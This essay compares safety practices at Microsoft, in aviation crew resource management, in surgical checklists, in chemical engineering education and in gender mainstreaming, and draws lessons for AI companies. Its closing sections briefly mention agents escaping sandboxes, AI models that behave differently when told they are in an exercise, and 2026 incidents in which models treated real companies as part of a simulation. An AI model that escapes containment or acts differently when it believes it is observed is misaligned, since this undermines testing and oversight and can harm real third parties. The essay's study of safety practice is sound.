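In 2001 a small team at Microsoft, the Secure Windows Initiative, went from one product group to another helping developers write safer code. Team member Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but that the team couldn't reach enough products. The same year, the computer worms Code Red and Nimda hit Microsoft software, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server. That autumn the group behind .NET, a programming platform, stopped development, trained everyone in security and looked for flaws in its code.

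On 15 January 2002 Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, emailed every full-time employee about what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when a team had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo with a scornful introduction. Gates had praised a change that stopped viruses spreading through Outlook, and The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation.

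In early 2002, several Microsoft product groups acted on the memo by holding "security pushes". All developers, testers, program managers and documentation writers took a training course, typically lasting half a day, and then searched their product for flaws. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) describe how the company turned these emergency efforts into a permanent process. They thought the live training worked especially well just before a push, because the whole team then used what it had learned.

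The Security Development Lifecycle began in July 2004 and became compulsory for any software that handled personal data, ran in an organisation or connected to a network. A stand-alone game for very young children was exempt. For everything else, the main requirements were:

- Yearly security training for the engineers.
- Threat modelling during design, followed by code reviews, automatic code scanning and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it breaks.
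- A security adviser from the central team, known as the "security buddy", who stayed with the product from planning to release.
- A Final Security Review by the central team, two to six months before the software was finished.

The central team was kept small so that product teams would stay responsible for their own code. Its members thought threat modelling was the most valuable step, provided teams acted on the results. They had less faith in hiring people to attack the finished product. If the attackers found many flaws in the final review, the right response was to repeat the earlier steps, because fixing only those flaws would leave others of the same kind.

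The early results were good. Microsoft counted 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in Windows Server 2003's first year than in Windows 2000's. In two years the company issued one security bulletin for the new version of its web server, for a component that customers had to install separately. Lipner and Howard said it was too early to draw firm conclusions. These counts include only the flaws that people found, so they depend on how hard people looked. Still, several products did better under the new process, and a 63% drop is hard to explain by luck.

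Microsoft's security programme was very thorough by the standards of most AI companies today. It had time in the schedule, support from senior leaders and an independent review. Twenty years later, a government panel concluded that the company's security culture was "inadequate".

#### The stolen key

In the meantime, Microsoft had shifted from selling software that customers installed and ran towards running the software itself as a cloud service. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud platform, wrote in the 2022 anniversary article that the company now had to operate software securely as well as develop it. Microsoft had also closed Trustworthy Computing as a separate group in 2014 and moved its staff into other divisions.

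In May and June 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. The key let them forge proof that they were somebody else. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. It was meant to work only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts as well.

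Companies normally replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand but stopped after a manual replacement contributed to a large cloud outage in 2021. It hadn't finished the automatic system that was supposed to take over, and nothing alerted anyone that an old key was still valid.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written, using detailed logs for which Microsoft charged extra. Microsoft then published a probable explanation of how the hackers had got the key, found that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, and took more than six months to correct the statement. The board, made up of government officials and private experts, compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. It accepted that any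 one of the failings might be understandable, but concluded that together they pointed to a company that had given security too low a priority and had moved away from the approach in Gates's memo.

The Security Development Lifecycle was built to find flaws in software before release, and it probably did. But pausing the replacement of keys was an operational decision to keep a service running, and a review before release could easily have missed it. Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when careful work on their models did not extend to the computers used to test them.

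#### Security in reviews and bonuses

Microsoft had already announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In May 2024, a month after the board's report came out, chief executive Nadella told employees in *Prioritizing security above all else* that security was now everyone's top priority. He wrote that anyone who had to choose between security and something else should "Do security", even if that delayed new features. Gates had given the same instruction 22 years earlier, but this time it affected pay. Security would count in hiring and rewards, and part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress. Microsoft also added a security priority to every employee's performance review.

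The instruction had its first public test within three weeks. Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved pictures of the user's screen so the user could search them later. Outside researchers found that a preview version stored the text from those pictures without adequate protection. In June Microsoft postponed the launch, and it released a redesigned version the following year. Postponing a prominent product is evidence that security could take priority over a deadline, though the evidence would have been stronger if the company's own reviewers had stopped the design before outsiders complained.

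The effect on executive pay is small. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, which reports executive pay to shareholders, gave security a 10% weight in CEO Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus. The target bonus was $7.5 million, so security was worth $750,000. The directors scored it at 140%, which raised that part to $1.05 million. Nadella's target stock award was $50 million and depended on revenue growth and shareholder returns. A security score of zero would therefore have cost him $1.05 million, compared with a target package of about $60 million.

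The directors' score was also a judgement, based largely on what the initiative had done. That summer, in July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first repair had failed to fix. The break-ins don't prove that the score was wrong, but they show that a company can make progress on its plan and still leave customers exposed.

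THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative (SFI) had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 5 of the initiative's 28 objectives as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists 3 as having reached their target, 3 as nearly there and 12 as having made significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the other 10 were further behind more than two and a half years after the initiative began.

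The best of the new figures are for controls that work even if nobody remembers their training. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login protects 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations. With this method, an employee who clicks on a fake email can't give away a password that is enough to log in. Training did little in the phishing trials, so this was probably a better investment than another lesson. Default settings also prevent 83% of the company's pipelines, the automated systems that build its software, from fetching components from unapproved sources.

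Microsoft concludes that such protections last only if someone checks them continuously, which fits what happened with the key. All these figures come from the company, though, and they measure progress towards its own objectives. They don't show how many intrusions the work has prevented.

### Crew resource management in aviation

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with landing gear that might not have locked. The other two crew members saw the fuel running down and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land. The jet ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

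Every member of the crew was qualified to fly and understood the importance of fuel, but the captain did not take in what the others knew. American accident investigators recommended training captains to use their crews better and other crew members to be more assertive. At a 1979 NASA workshop for airlines on the same problem, researchers traced many accidents to poor communication, leadership and decisions in the cockpit. Training for these skills became known as cockpit resource management, and later as crew resource management.

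#### From "charm school" to the simulator

*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), by the University of Texas psychologists Robert Helmreich, Ashleigh Merritt and John Wilhelm, describes the history of this training. United Airlines started the first comprehensive programme in 1981, borrowing heavily from courses for business managers. In seminars, pilots analysed their own leadership styles and played games that had little to do with flying. Many pilots accepted the programme, but some called it "charm school" and thought the airline was trying to manipulate their personalities.

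The complaint was partly fair. A pilot who learns in a classroom that he is too domineering still has to work out what to do differently when a warning light comes on. Later courses dealt more with flying, including how to brief a crew, divide the work in an emergency and notice when everyone is looking at the same instrument. Some pilots still disliked the psychological jargon. Airlines also brought cabin crew, dispatchers and maintenance staff into the training, since they may know something the pilots don't.

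The largest change was practising the skills in a flight simulator. In line-oriented flight training, a full crew flies a complete trip, with paperwork, radio calls and perhaps an electrical fault as the weather gets worse at the destination. The instructor doesn't interrupt, and afterwards the crew goes over what happened, often with a video of the flight. Nobody can fail, so people can admit mistakes and try things they would avoid in a test.

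Assessment of teamwork came separately, in 1990, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, introduced the Advanced Qualification Program. Airlines that volunteered to join could design more of their own training, but in return they had to combine teamwork with technical flying and assess both in a full simulated flight. A pilot who handled the controls well but ignored a colleague's warning could now be marked down. The FAA also made crew resource management training compulsory at the major airlines, from 1998 for pilots and from 1999 for cabin crew and dispatchers.

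Over about 17 years, the training went from a seminar that pilots could laugh at to one of the requirements for keeping their jobs. Still, Helmreich and colleagues reported that a small number of pilots rejected the ideas, and that a few came out of the training more hostile than before. Attitudes also slipped over time, even among pilots who took refresher courses. The best results came from programmes that combined classroom teaching with simulator practice and repeated both.

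#### What the reviews found

*Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (Eduardo Salas and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 evaluations of the training in aviation, medicine, shipping and other dangerous work, using the four levels of reaction, learning, behaviour and results. People generally liked the training, but the findings on learning and behaviour were mixed, and it was unclear whether the training made organisations safer.

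Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) were more positive about behaviour. They pooled the results of 16 evaluations in a meta-analysis and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The sample was small, and some of the evaluations were weak. But trained observers had often assessed behaviour by watching crews, which is much better evidence than a feedback form. Neither review could determine the effect on accidents.

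Probably no one will ever show that a training course reduces airline accidents. Suppose an airline has one serious accident every two years, which would be a terrible record today, and a course halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the airline would need about 68 accidents in its records, which would take roughly 90 years before the course and 90 years after it. Flying has become far safer since 1978, but airlines also got better engines, better weather forecasts and instruments that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

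Defenders of crew resource management training often mention a United flight that lost all its normal steering over Iowa in 1989. The crew and an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger worked out how to steer with the engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The captain gave the training much of the credit. This is one case, and a good crew might have done the same without the training, though an earlier crew from the same airline had failed to speak up clearly near Portland.

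Aviation also learns from events that never became accidents. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before anyone uses the reports. The FAA generally won't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA can't punish anyone, so pilots have little reason to fear the people who read their reports. Trainers can turn reports of near misses into simulator exercises.

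### The surgical checklist

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation, and its results are easier to measure in surgery because patients die after operations far more often than airliners crash. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, the team confirms who the patient is and whether they have allergies. Before the first cut, everyone introduces themselves, and the team confirms the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Before the patient leaves the operating room, the team counts the instruments and sponges.

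Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The checklist appeared to have prevented nearly half the deaths, and hospitals around the world adopted it within a few years.

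The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed to the drop in deaths. Staff also knew that researchers were watching. After the change, teams carried out a basic set of six safety measures in only 57% of operations, up from 34%. That is a large improvement, but it seems modest for such a large drop in deaths.

#### Ontario

A much bigger test followed in Ontario, Canada, which from July 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

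| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues)** | | |
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| **Ontario (Urbach and colleagues)** | | |
| Operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. At the old death rate, about 755 patients would have died in the three months after adoption. At the rate Urbach and colleagues found, the figure was about 690. If the checklist had worked as well as it did in the eight hospitals, it would have been about 400. The result rules out anything like a halving of deaths but not a useful benefit, because the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20%, or some 150 lives in three months.

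#### Why it didn't work as well

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and leading figure in patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams probably hadn't really used the checklist. Hospitals' almost complete compliance was self-reported, and a nurse can tick "team introduced" while the surgeon is still washing. Leape also thought three months was too short to change how a surgical team works.

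Hospital records can show that surgical teams completed a checklist when they skipped most of it. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision checklist every time. No team carried out all 13 items, and the average was 4.

The other explanation is that the first study overestimated the checklist's benefit. Its hospitals had volunteered and had local leaders who believed in the project. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing most of what the checklist required, such as giving antibiotics on time, in which case even perfect use would have saved few lives.

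Both explanations are probably partly right, but Leape's gets some support from hospitals that trained their teams. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff spent about two months preparing, closed the operating rooms for a day of training based on crew resource management, and then had a year of follow-up calls. They learned to question one another and to hold briefings with checklists. Deaths fell by 18% in a year at the 74 hospitals that had taken part, compared with 7% at the 34 that hadn't yet. The department didn't choose at random which hospitals trained first, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

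A randomised trial in Norway also favoured the checklist. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments at two hospitals in a random order, and the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not significantly. Given these results, it seems more likely that hospitals benefit only when teams carry out the steps on the checklist than that the checklist is useless. A rule that rewards reported use doesn't measure whether teams carry out those steps.

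An AI company could easily repeat Ontario's mistake. If it required staff to tick a "sandbox isolated" box on a form, every form would soon have a tick. The company could find out how many ticks were accurate by observing a sample of launches, as Levy and colleagues did with operations.

### T2 Laboratories and the chemical engineering degree

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive in a single reactor. Its two owners were a chemist and a chemical engineer. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the reactor's cooling failed. The operator had someone call the owners, who came to the plant, and the chemical engineer went to the control room to help. About ten minutes after the call, the reactor exploded, killing him and three employees and injuring 32 people, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

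The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but can't issue fines, published its report on T2 in 2009. The reaction gave off heat, and without cooling it became hot enough to start a second reaction that gave off much more. The owners hadn't known about the second reaction. The cooling system had no backup, and the rupture disk, meant to burst and relieve the pressure, couldn't cope with a runaway reaction. Several early batches had become unexpectedly hot, but T2 adjusted the procedure, carried on, and later made the batches bigger. The investigators found no sign that the company had ever done a full hazard study, in which a team goes through each part of a plant and asks what would happen if, say, the flow stopped.

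The engineer had a personal interest in the reactor's safety, because his own life depended on it. But he didn't recognise the danger, and he walked towards the reactor when it failed. The investigators asked whether anyone had taught him to recognise it.

They found that most American chemical engineering degrees did not specifically teach students to recognise reactive hazards. They cited a 2006 survey by a process safety centre at Texas A&M University in which only 11% of departments required a process safety course and another 13% offered one as an option. The board recommended that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers work with ABET to add reactive hazards to the degree requirements.

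Since the 2012–13 academic year, ABET's criteria for chemical engineering have required students to learn to design, analyse and control processes "including the hazards associated with these processes". A department that ignores this requirement risks losing its accreditation. The chemical engineers' professional institute supplied teaching materials, which helped lecturers who had never worked in a plant.

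The change was slow, however, and did nothing for engineers already working. Students who started under the new rule would typically have graduated in 2016, more than eight years after the explosion. ABET normally reviews a degree every six years, so a department that had passed review just before the change might not have had to show compliance until about 2018.

As in computing, ABET lets departments decide how much safety to teach. One department might have students calculate how fast a reactor heats up when its cooling fails and then design a pressure relief system for it, while another might add two lectures and a quiz to an existing design course. Repeating the 2006 count of compulsory safety courses would therefore miss some good teaching and do little to identify poor teaching.

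It is even harder to establish whether fewer people die as a result. The board had earlier counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and 2001, or about eight a year, and few of them would have depended on what one recent graduate knew. A department could at least test whether students notice the hazard, by giving final-year students the T2 design with the name removed and counting how many ask what happens if the cooling fails.

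The criterion is still stronger than ABET's general ethics requirement for computing degrees because it makes hazards part of process design. Departments therefore find it harder to leave the subject to a guest lecture at the end of term.

### What differed, and where AI fits

The four fields had different ways of making people comply, and different chances to practise and learn from mistakes.

| Field | Who can enforce it | Practice under realistic conditions | Incident data | Professional licence |
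|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A regulator that can ground pilots and airlines | Full crews in simulators, with graded flights | Flight recorders, public investigations and confidential reports | Required, with regular retesting |
| Surgery | Hospitals and health authorities | Varies widely between hospitals | Good records of deaths, weaker ones of near misses | Required, but doesn't test use of the checklist |
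| Chemical engineering | ABET for degrees, safety regulators for plants | Mostly calculations and design projects | Public investigations of major accidents | Many American engineers in industry don't need one |
| Software security at Microsoft | Mainly the company, with pressure from customers and government | Teams search their own products for flaws | Public lists of vulnerabilities, patchier information on break-ins | Not normally required |
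| AI | Mainly the companies, with some legal duties in the EU and California | Possible at low cost, but not standard | Company disclosures and some reports to authorities | Not normally required |

Enforcement isn't enough by itself. Ontario had a government requirement and public reporting, but the requirement applied to a record of the work, and there was little measurable benefit. Microsoft had less outside enforcement in 2004 but probably improved its software a great deal, because engineers changed how they designed and tested it. Its rule applied to the work itself, at least until the business moved to services that the original process hadn't been built for.

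Aviation had the strongest combination of practice, grading and reporting. Pilots practise with a real crew while an examiner watches, and a poor result has consequences. They also report near misses, which become new exercises. If an AI company had to start with one of these, it should probably be practice, which doesn't require waiting for a regulator. Grading can come later, once engineers accept that the exercises resemble their work; the airlines' early seminars show the risk of reversing that order.

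Aviation's sharing of incident data is harder to copy. An airline can learn from another airline's near miss because NASA collects the report and removes the names. AI companies publish some of their incidents, and the law requires them to report certain serious ones, but an engineer who notices an open connection at one company has no comparable way to warn engineers at the others. Commercial secrecy makes sharing difficult, since a useful report might reveal how a company trains or tests its models. Airlines also compete, but they found that a crash at one airline frightened every airline's passengers, so they had a reason to share safety information.

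Licensing looks even further away. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most employers didn't require the licence, so engineers had little reason to sit the exam. A licence for everyone who works on AI would also cover very different jobs, from training the largest models to connecting a chatbot to a shop's order system. It would be more practical to require a qualification for a few dangerous tasks, such as running hacking tests on a new model, just as pilots need a separate rating to fly a large jet.

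AI has a large advantage because many of its checks can run without anyone's cooperation. A hospital relies on the surgeon to introduce himself before operating, but a launch script can block a test from starting while the sandbox has a route to the internet. Microsoft's login protection works the same way. People can still switch off such a check when it gets in the way, as Microsoft did with key replacement, so someone has to be alerted when that happens and have the authority to require that it be turned back on.

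AI also changes faster than the other fields. A pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for ten years, and surgeons still use much the same checklist as in 2009. A product team may replace its model several times a year, and each new model can do things the old one couldn't. Yearly training suited Microsoft in 2005, when a new version of Windows took years to develop, but an engineer who learned last spring how an agent escapes a sandbox may have learned a method that the current agent doesn't need.

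A simulator is also only as good as its designers' knowledge of what it imitates. Engineers know how a jet behaves when an engine fails, and it behaves the same way in an exercise as on any other flight. An AI model may behave differently if it is told that it is in an exercise. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's models treated real companies as part of a simulation, partly because their instructions had described the environment as simulated. Exercises can reproduce failures like that once somebody has seen them, but they can't prepare engineers well for new ones, so engineers also need to practise stopping a run before they understand what is going wrong.

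## What evaluations of gender mainstreaming found

After the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing, nearly all aid agencies and governments promised to consider gender equality in everything they did, from schools to roads, and to make it the responsibility of all their staff. This was a broader change than the ones asked of pilots, surgeons and software developers, who each had to bring one new concern into one kind of work. Evaluators have been checking the results ever since. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safety, although companies use many of the same tools.

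### The tools

An aid agency that pays for village wells, for example, might use five tools.

- A policy states that projects must benefit women as well as men, so staff have to consider who fetches the water.
- Training teaches the engineers to ask women where a well should go.
- A focal point in each country office advises colleagues on gender, much as a champion advises a product team on safety.
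- A marker scores each project on how much it aims to do for gender equality, so managers can see which projects do nothing. The OECD's version runs from 0 (not an aim) to 2 (the main aim).
- Budget tracking adds up what the agency spends on gender equality and compares it with what the agency promised.

### Twenty-six evaluations

The broadest review is *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011), a working paper for the African Development Bank. Risby and Todd collected about 100 evaluations of aid agencies from 1990 to 2010 and kept the 26 that dealt with gender across a whole theme or organisation. They left out managers' reviews of their own work. The Bank isn't covered because it had never evaluated its work on gender.

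The evaluations concluded that mainstreaming had not led all staff to take responsibility for gender issues. All 26 discussed leadership, which was mostly weak or faded after a few years, and 16 cited competing priorities as a cause. 22 found that agencies made too little use of gender analysis, which means working out how a project would affect women and men differently. Canada's aid agency required this analysis in its projects, but it was missing from 23% of them and fell short of the policy in another 67%, so about one project in ten complied.

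Most of the tools didn't last long. Evaluators couldn't find Norway's action plan in the aid agency's archive, and a former adviser's account suggested that it had "died a quiet death". Britain's aid agency had an excellent manual, but the staff interviewed hardly knew it. Dutch officials treated a compulsory screening test as "an administrative ritual".

Training did little better. Britain's agency ended compulsory gender training in the late 1990s and planned to cover the subject in its other courses instead, but in practice the training stopped. Evaluators who visited three country offices found nobody who could remember having any. A European Commission course in Madagascar went well, but it lasted five days, the organisers had first studied what the project managers needed, and there was more training two years later. In Kenya, some road engineers found their gender training "a real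 eye-opener", but under their performance contracts they were still judged on the quality of the roads.

Risby and Todd did not formally grade the quality of the evaluations, and few of the evaluations had good data on results. Their synthesis is therefore much better evidence on whether agencies did what they had planned than on whether women's lives improved. It is persuasive mainly because the same failures recur. For example, World Bank evaluations in 1995, 2005 and 2010 found almost identical problems with incentives and accountability.

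### Policy evaporation

People in the field call this gradual loss "policy evaporation". Longwe (1997), in *The evaporation of gender policies in the patriarchal cooking pot*, compared the typical aid agency to a pot in which gender policies boil away. She argued that this happens because the policies threaten the agency's male-dominated traditions and would upset its comfortable relationship with the governments that receive the aid.

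A commitment can also be lost without anyone opposing it. Suppose an agency plans 100 wells and promises that women will help choose the sites. If the promise has to pass through five steps, and each step carries it out for only 80% of the wells still covered, women will help choose the sites for about 33 wells.

| Step | Wells for which the promise survives |
|---|---|
| The country office puts it in its plan | 80 |
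| The project design includes it | 64 |
| The budget pays for meetings with the women | 51 |
| Field staff hold the meetings | 41 |
| The builders use the site that the women chose | 33 |

If each of the five steps is carried out 80% of the time, the agency keeps its promise at only about a third of the wells (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though everyone involved can truthfully report doing most of what they were asked. An evaluator who checks only the design documents will report 64%, nearly double the real figure. Perfect training for the field staff would raise the result only to 41%, because it fixes only one of the five steps.

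In real agencies, the share lost varies from step to step. Risby and Todd say the drop after approval is especially common, because staff include gender in a design to get it approved and then focus on what they see as the project's main purpose.

### Focal points

Gender focal points were a cheaper substitute for specialists. At the UN Development Programme, they were often the most junior staff, had no job description and handled gender alongside many other tasks. Norway's network of focal points had collapsed by 2004 because it lacked status, a clear mandate and support from managers.

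Sweden's experience is more worrying because its focal points knew the subject well. Their colleagues in the embassies concluded that gender was the focal point's job and stopped thinking about it themselves. Evaluators reported this in 2002, and in 2010 they found that focal points still had trouble influencing colleagues. Britain's agency made all staff responsible instead, but its evaluators wrote that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility".

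*Connecting the Dots* (2025), in which evaluators at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) compare findings from several development banks, concludes that gender focal points and specialists make a difference when they have authority and clear roles. Gender also has to be a defined part of their work programme, because an extra task is easy to drop.

### Markers and the World Bank's tag

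Staff usually score a project when they design it, so a gender marker mainly records their intentions. Risby and Todd report this weakness in the British marker, which staff also interpreted in different ways. According to the African Development Bank (2020), even a project with token measures and no visible effect on women could count as having mainstreamed gender.

The best recent evidence on markers comes from the World Bank, whose Independent Evaluation Group reported in 2024 on the bank's work from 2012 to 2023. The bank introduced a "gender tag" in its 2017 financial year. A project gets the tag if its design identifies a gap between women and men and includes actions to narrow it and an indicator to measure progress. The bank assesses this right after its board approves the project. The first target was to tag 55% of projects, but several regional departments set themselves higher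 targets, some as high as 100%.

To assess the tag, the World Bank's evaluators developed their own score from 0 to 100, based on the text of project documents and other project features. They checked the scoring method against projects they had reviewed by hand.

| Score | Share of projects in 2012 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 15 (the evaluators' usual threshold for "gender-relevant") | 44% | 93% |
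| Above 25 | 13% | 39% |
| Above 55 (projects with gender equality as an aim or a major component) | 2% | 3% |

A project with a score of 20 or 25 typically counts how many women it reaches and perhaps offers them some training. Such projects became much more numerous, while the share of ambitious ones hardly changed. The tag also became easier to get. At first, the number of tagged projects was about the same as the number that scored above 15. By 2023 nearly every project had the tag, including those that scored barely above zero.

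The advisory service of the International Finance Corporation, the bank's private-sector arm, had a target of only 30% and brought in more gender experts. More than a third of its projects still scored zero in 2023, but the share scoring above 55 had risen from 2% to 23%. The modest target seems to have left staff free to concentrate on projects where they could achieve something, although this was not a controlled experiment and advisory work differs from lending.

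The tag did some good. Of the World Bank staff who answered a survey, 57% called it useful or very useful, and the bank's evaluators credit it with enforcing a minimum standard. The evaluators couldn't establish how much women had gained. The World Bank notes that when they began, only 92 of the gender-relevant projects approved under its 2016 strategy had a completion report, and many indicators were missing or had no starting value. They found that some badly designed projects succeeded because experts helped to carry them out, and that some well-designed ones failed for lack of such help.

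The Asian Development Bank is the only multilateral development bank that rates gender results when a project ends, according to DevelopmentAid's *Independent Evaluation report urges ADB to deepen gender equality initiatives*. Its evaluators think the ratings still leave out some of what matters. The EBRD's evaluators cite an earlier review of 72 of the bank's projects, in which 47 (65%) delivered their gender results.

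### The EU budget

The European Union has a treaty duty to promote equality between women and men in all its activities. The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) examined whether the European Commission had applied this duty to EU spending since 2014. The auditors read the budget documents, examined five funds that made up two-thirds of the 2014–2020 budget, and looked closely at 12 programmes in Spain and Romania.

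Of the EU's 58 spending programmes, four had gender equality as a stated objective. Only 29 of more than 1,000 performance indicators concerned it, and the Commission's proposals for the next budget kept 10 of those. In 2017 and 2018, the Commission's internal quality board examined 129 assessments of planned laws and policies, and only 6 mentioned gender equality.

The Commission hardly tracked spending on gender equality. In 2020, 34 programmes reported something about gender, but only 10 estimated how much they spent on it, and they used different methods, so nobody could add the estimates up. The Commission did track climate spending across the budget, with a target of 20%, which suggests that low priority was more of an obstacle than technical difficulty. However, the auditors worried that the climate figures were too high.

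The European Court of Auditors found that programmes did better where the law set out detailed requirements. The largest programme, which pays farmers directly, had none. In Sweden in 2019, women made up 16% of applicants for these payments and received 7% of the money. Women tend to have smaller farms, which may explain much of the gap. Swedish officials had good data on inequality in farming, but told the auditors they couldn't correct it through gender budgeting because they only carried out a policy designed elsewhere.

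### Underfunded or wrong?

Defenders of mainstreaming can reply that hardly anyone has tried it properly, because training courses and manuals can't make up for a shortage of gender staff. In 2009 the World Bank had 267 staff formally assigned to the environment and 16 to gender. The Asian Development Bank planned for four gender specialists at its headquarters and had two until 2008.

The UN's 1997 principles stated that agencies would still need gender units, focal points and programmes for women, so mainstreaming was not meant to replace specialists. Many agencies now combine mainstreaming with specialist work. The World Bank, for instance, runs gender innovation labs that test what works, and finances some projects whose stated purpose is to reduce inequality.

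The defence is fair but hard to test, because its proponents can blame any failure on a lack of money. Risby and Todd make a similar point about the usual remedy, stronger incentives and accountability. Almost no agency had a coherent system for these, so the benefits were mostly hypothetical. Mainstreaming may also make cuts more likely, because a manager has to defend closing a gender unit but may not even notice when a shared duty lapses, as seems to have happened with Britain's training.

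The combined approach has not solved the problem either. *RBESA*, the UN refugee agency's regional report for 2025, reports that the UN has reached parity between women and men in professional and higher posts overall, but that mainstreaming in its country work remains slow. A head office can count and fill posts itself, but it has much less control over a project that passes through a country office, a ministry and a contractor.

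### What carries over to AI safety

The findings about organisations probably carry over best to AI safety. Product teams also have to get a design approved and then build it under pressure, so a company should expect to lose some safety commitments between approval and release. An engineer who has separate templates for privacy, accessibility, fairness, security and safety may agree with the aid worker's complaint that "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." A safety champion whose colleagues leave safety to them is in the same position as Sweden's focal points.

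The World Bank's tag shows the risk of setting targets. Suppose a company tags a product as safe by design if its documents list a threat, a defence and a test. If managers demand that all 60 of the company's products get the tag, some teams will write down the easiest threat. The company would probably do better to require a few basic checks for every product and spend its specialists' time on the ten that could do serious harm.

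Longwe's explanation applies less well to AI safety. Few engineers are defending a tradition that depends on insecure sandboxes, though many will resist a check that delays their launch.

The largest difference is that engineers can test many technical hazards directly. It may take ten years to learn whether a project that gives wives a legal share of the family's land has given them any say over it, and the result also depends on husbands, courts and harvests. An engineer can find out in minutes whether the refund agent still stays within its limit. Checking 20 tagged products might take a few days, and the company would learn how many of the promises in their design documents still held.

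Some AI hazards are harder to assess. Evaluating whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it raises problems closer to those gender evaluators face. People disagree about what counts as harm, the effect may take years to appear, and much of it depends on the rest of the user's life. A company that gives such a problem to all its engineers, with a course and a marker, should expect roughly the results the aid agencies got. It will need specialists who have their own budget and follow users long after launch.
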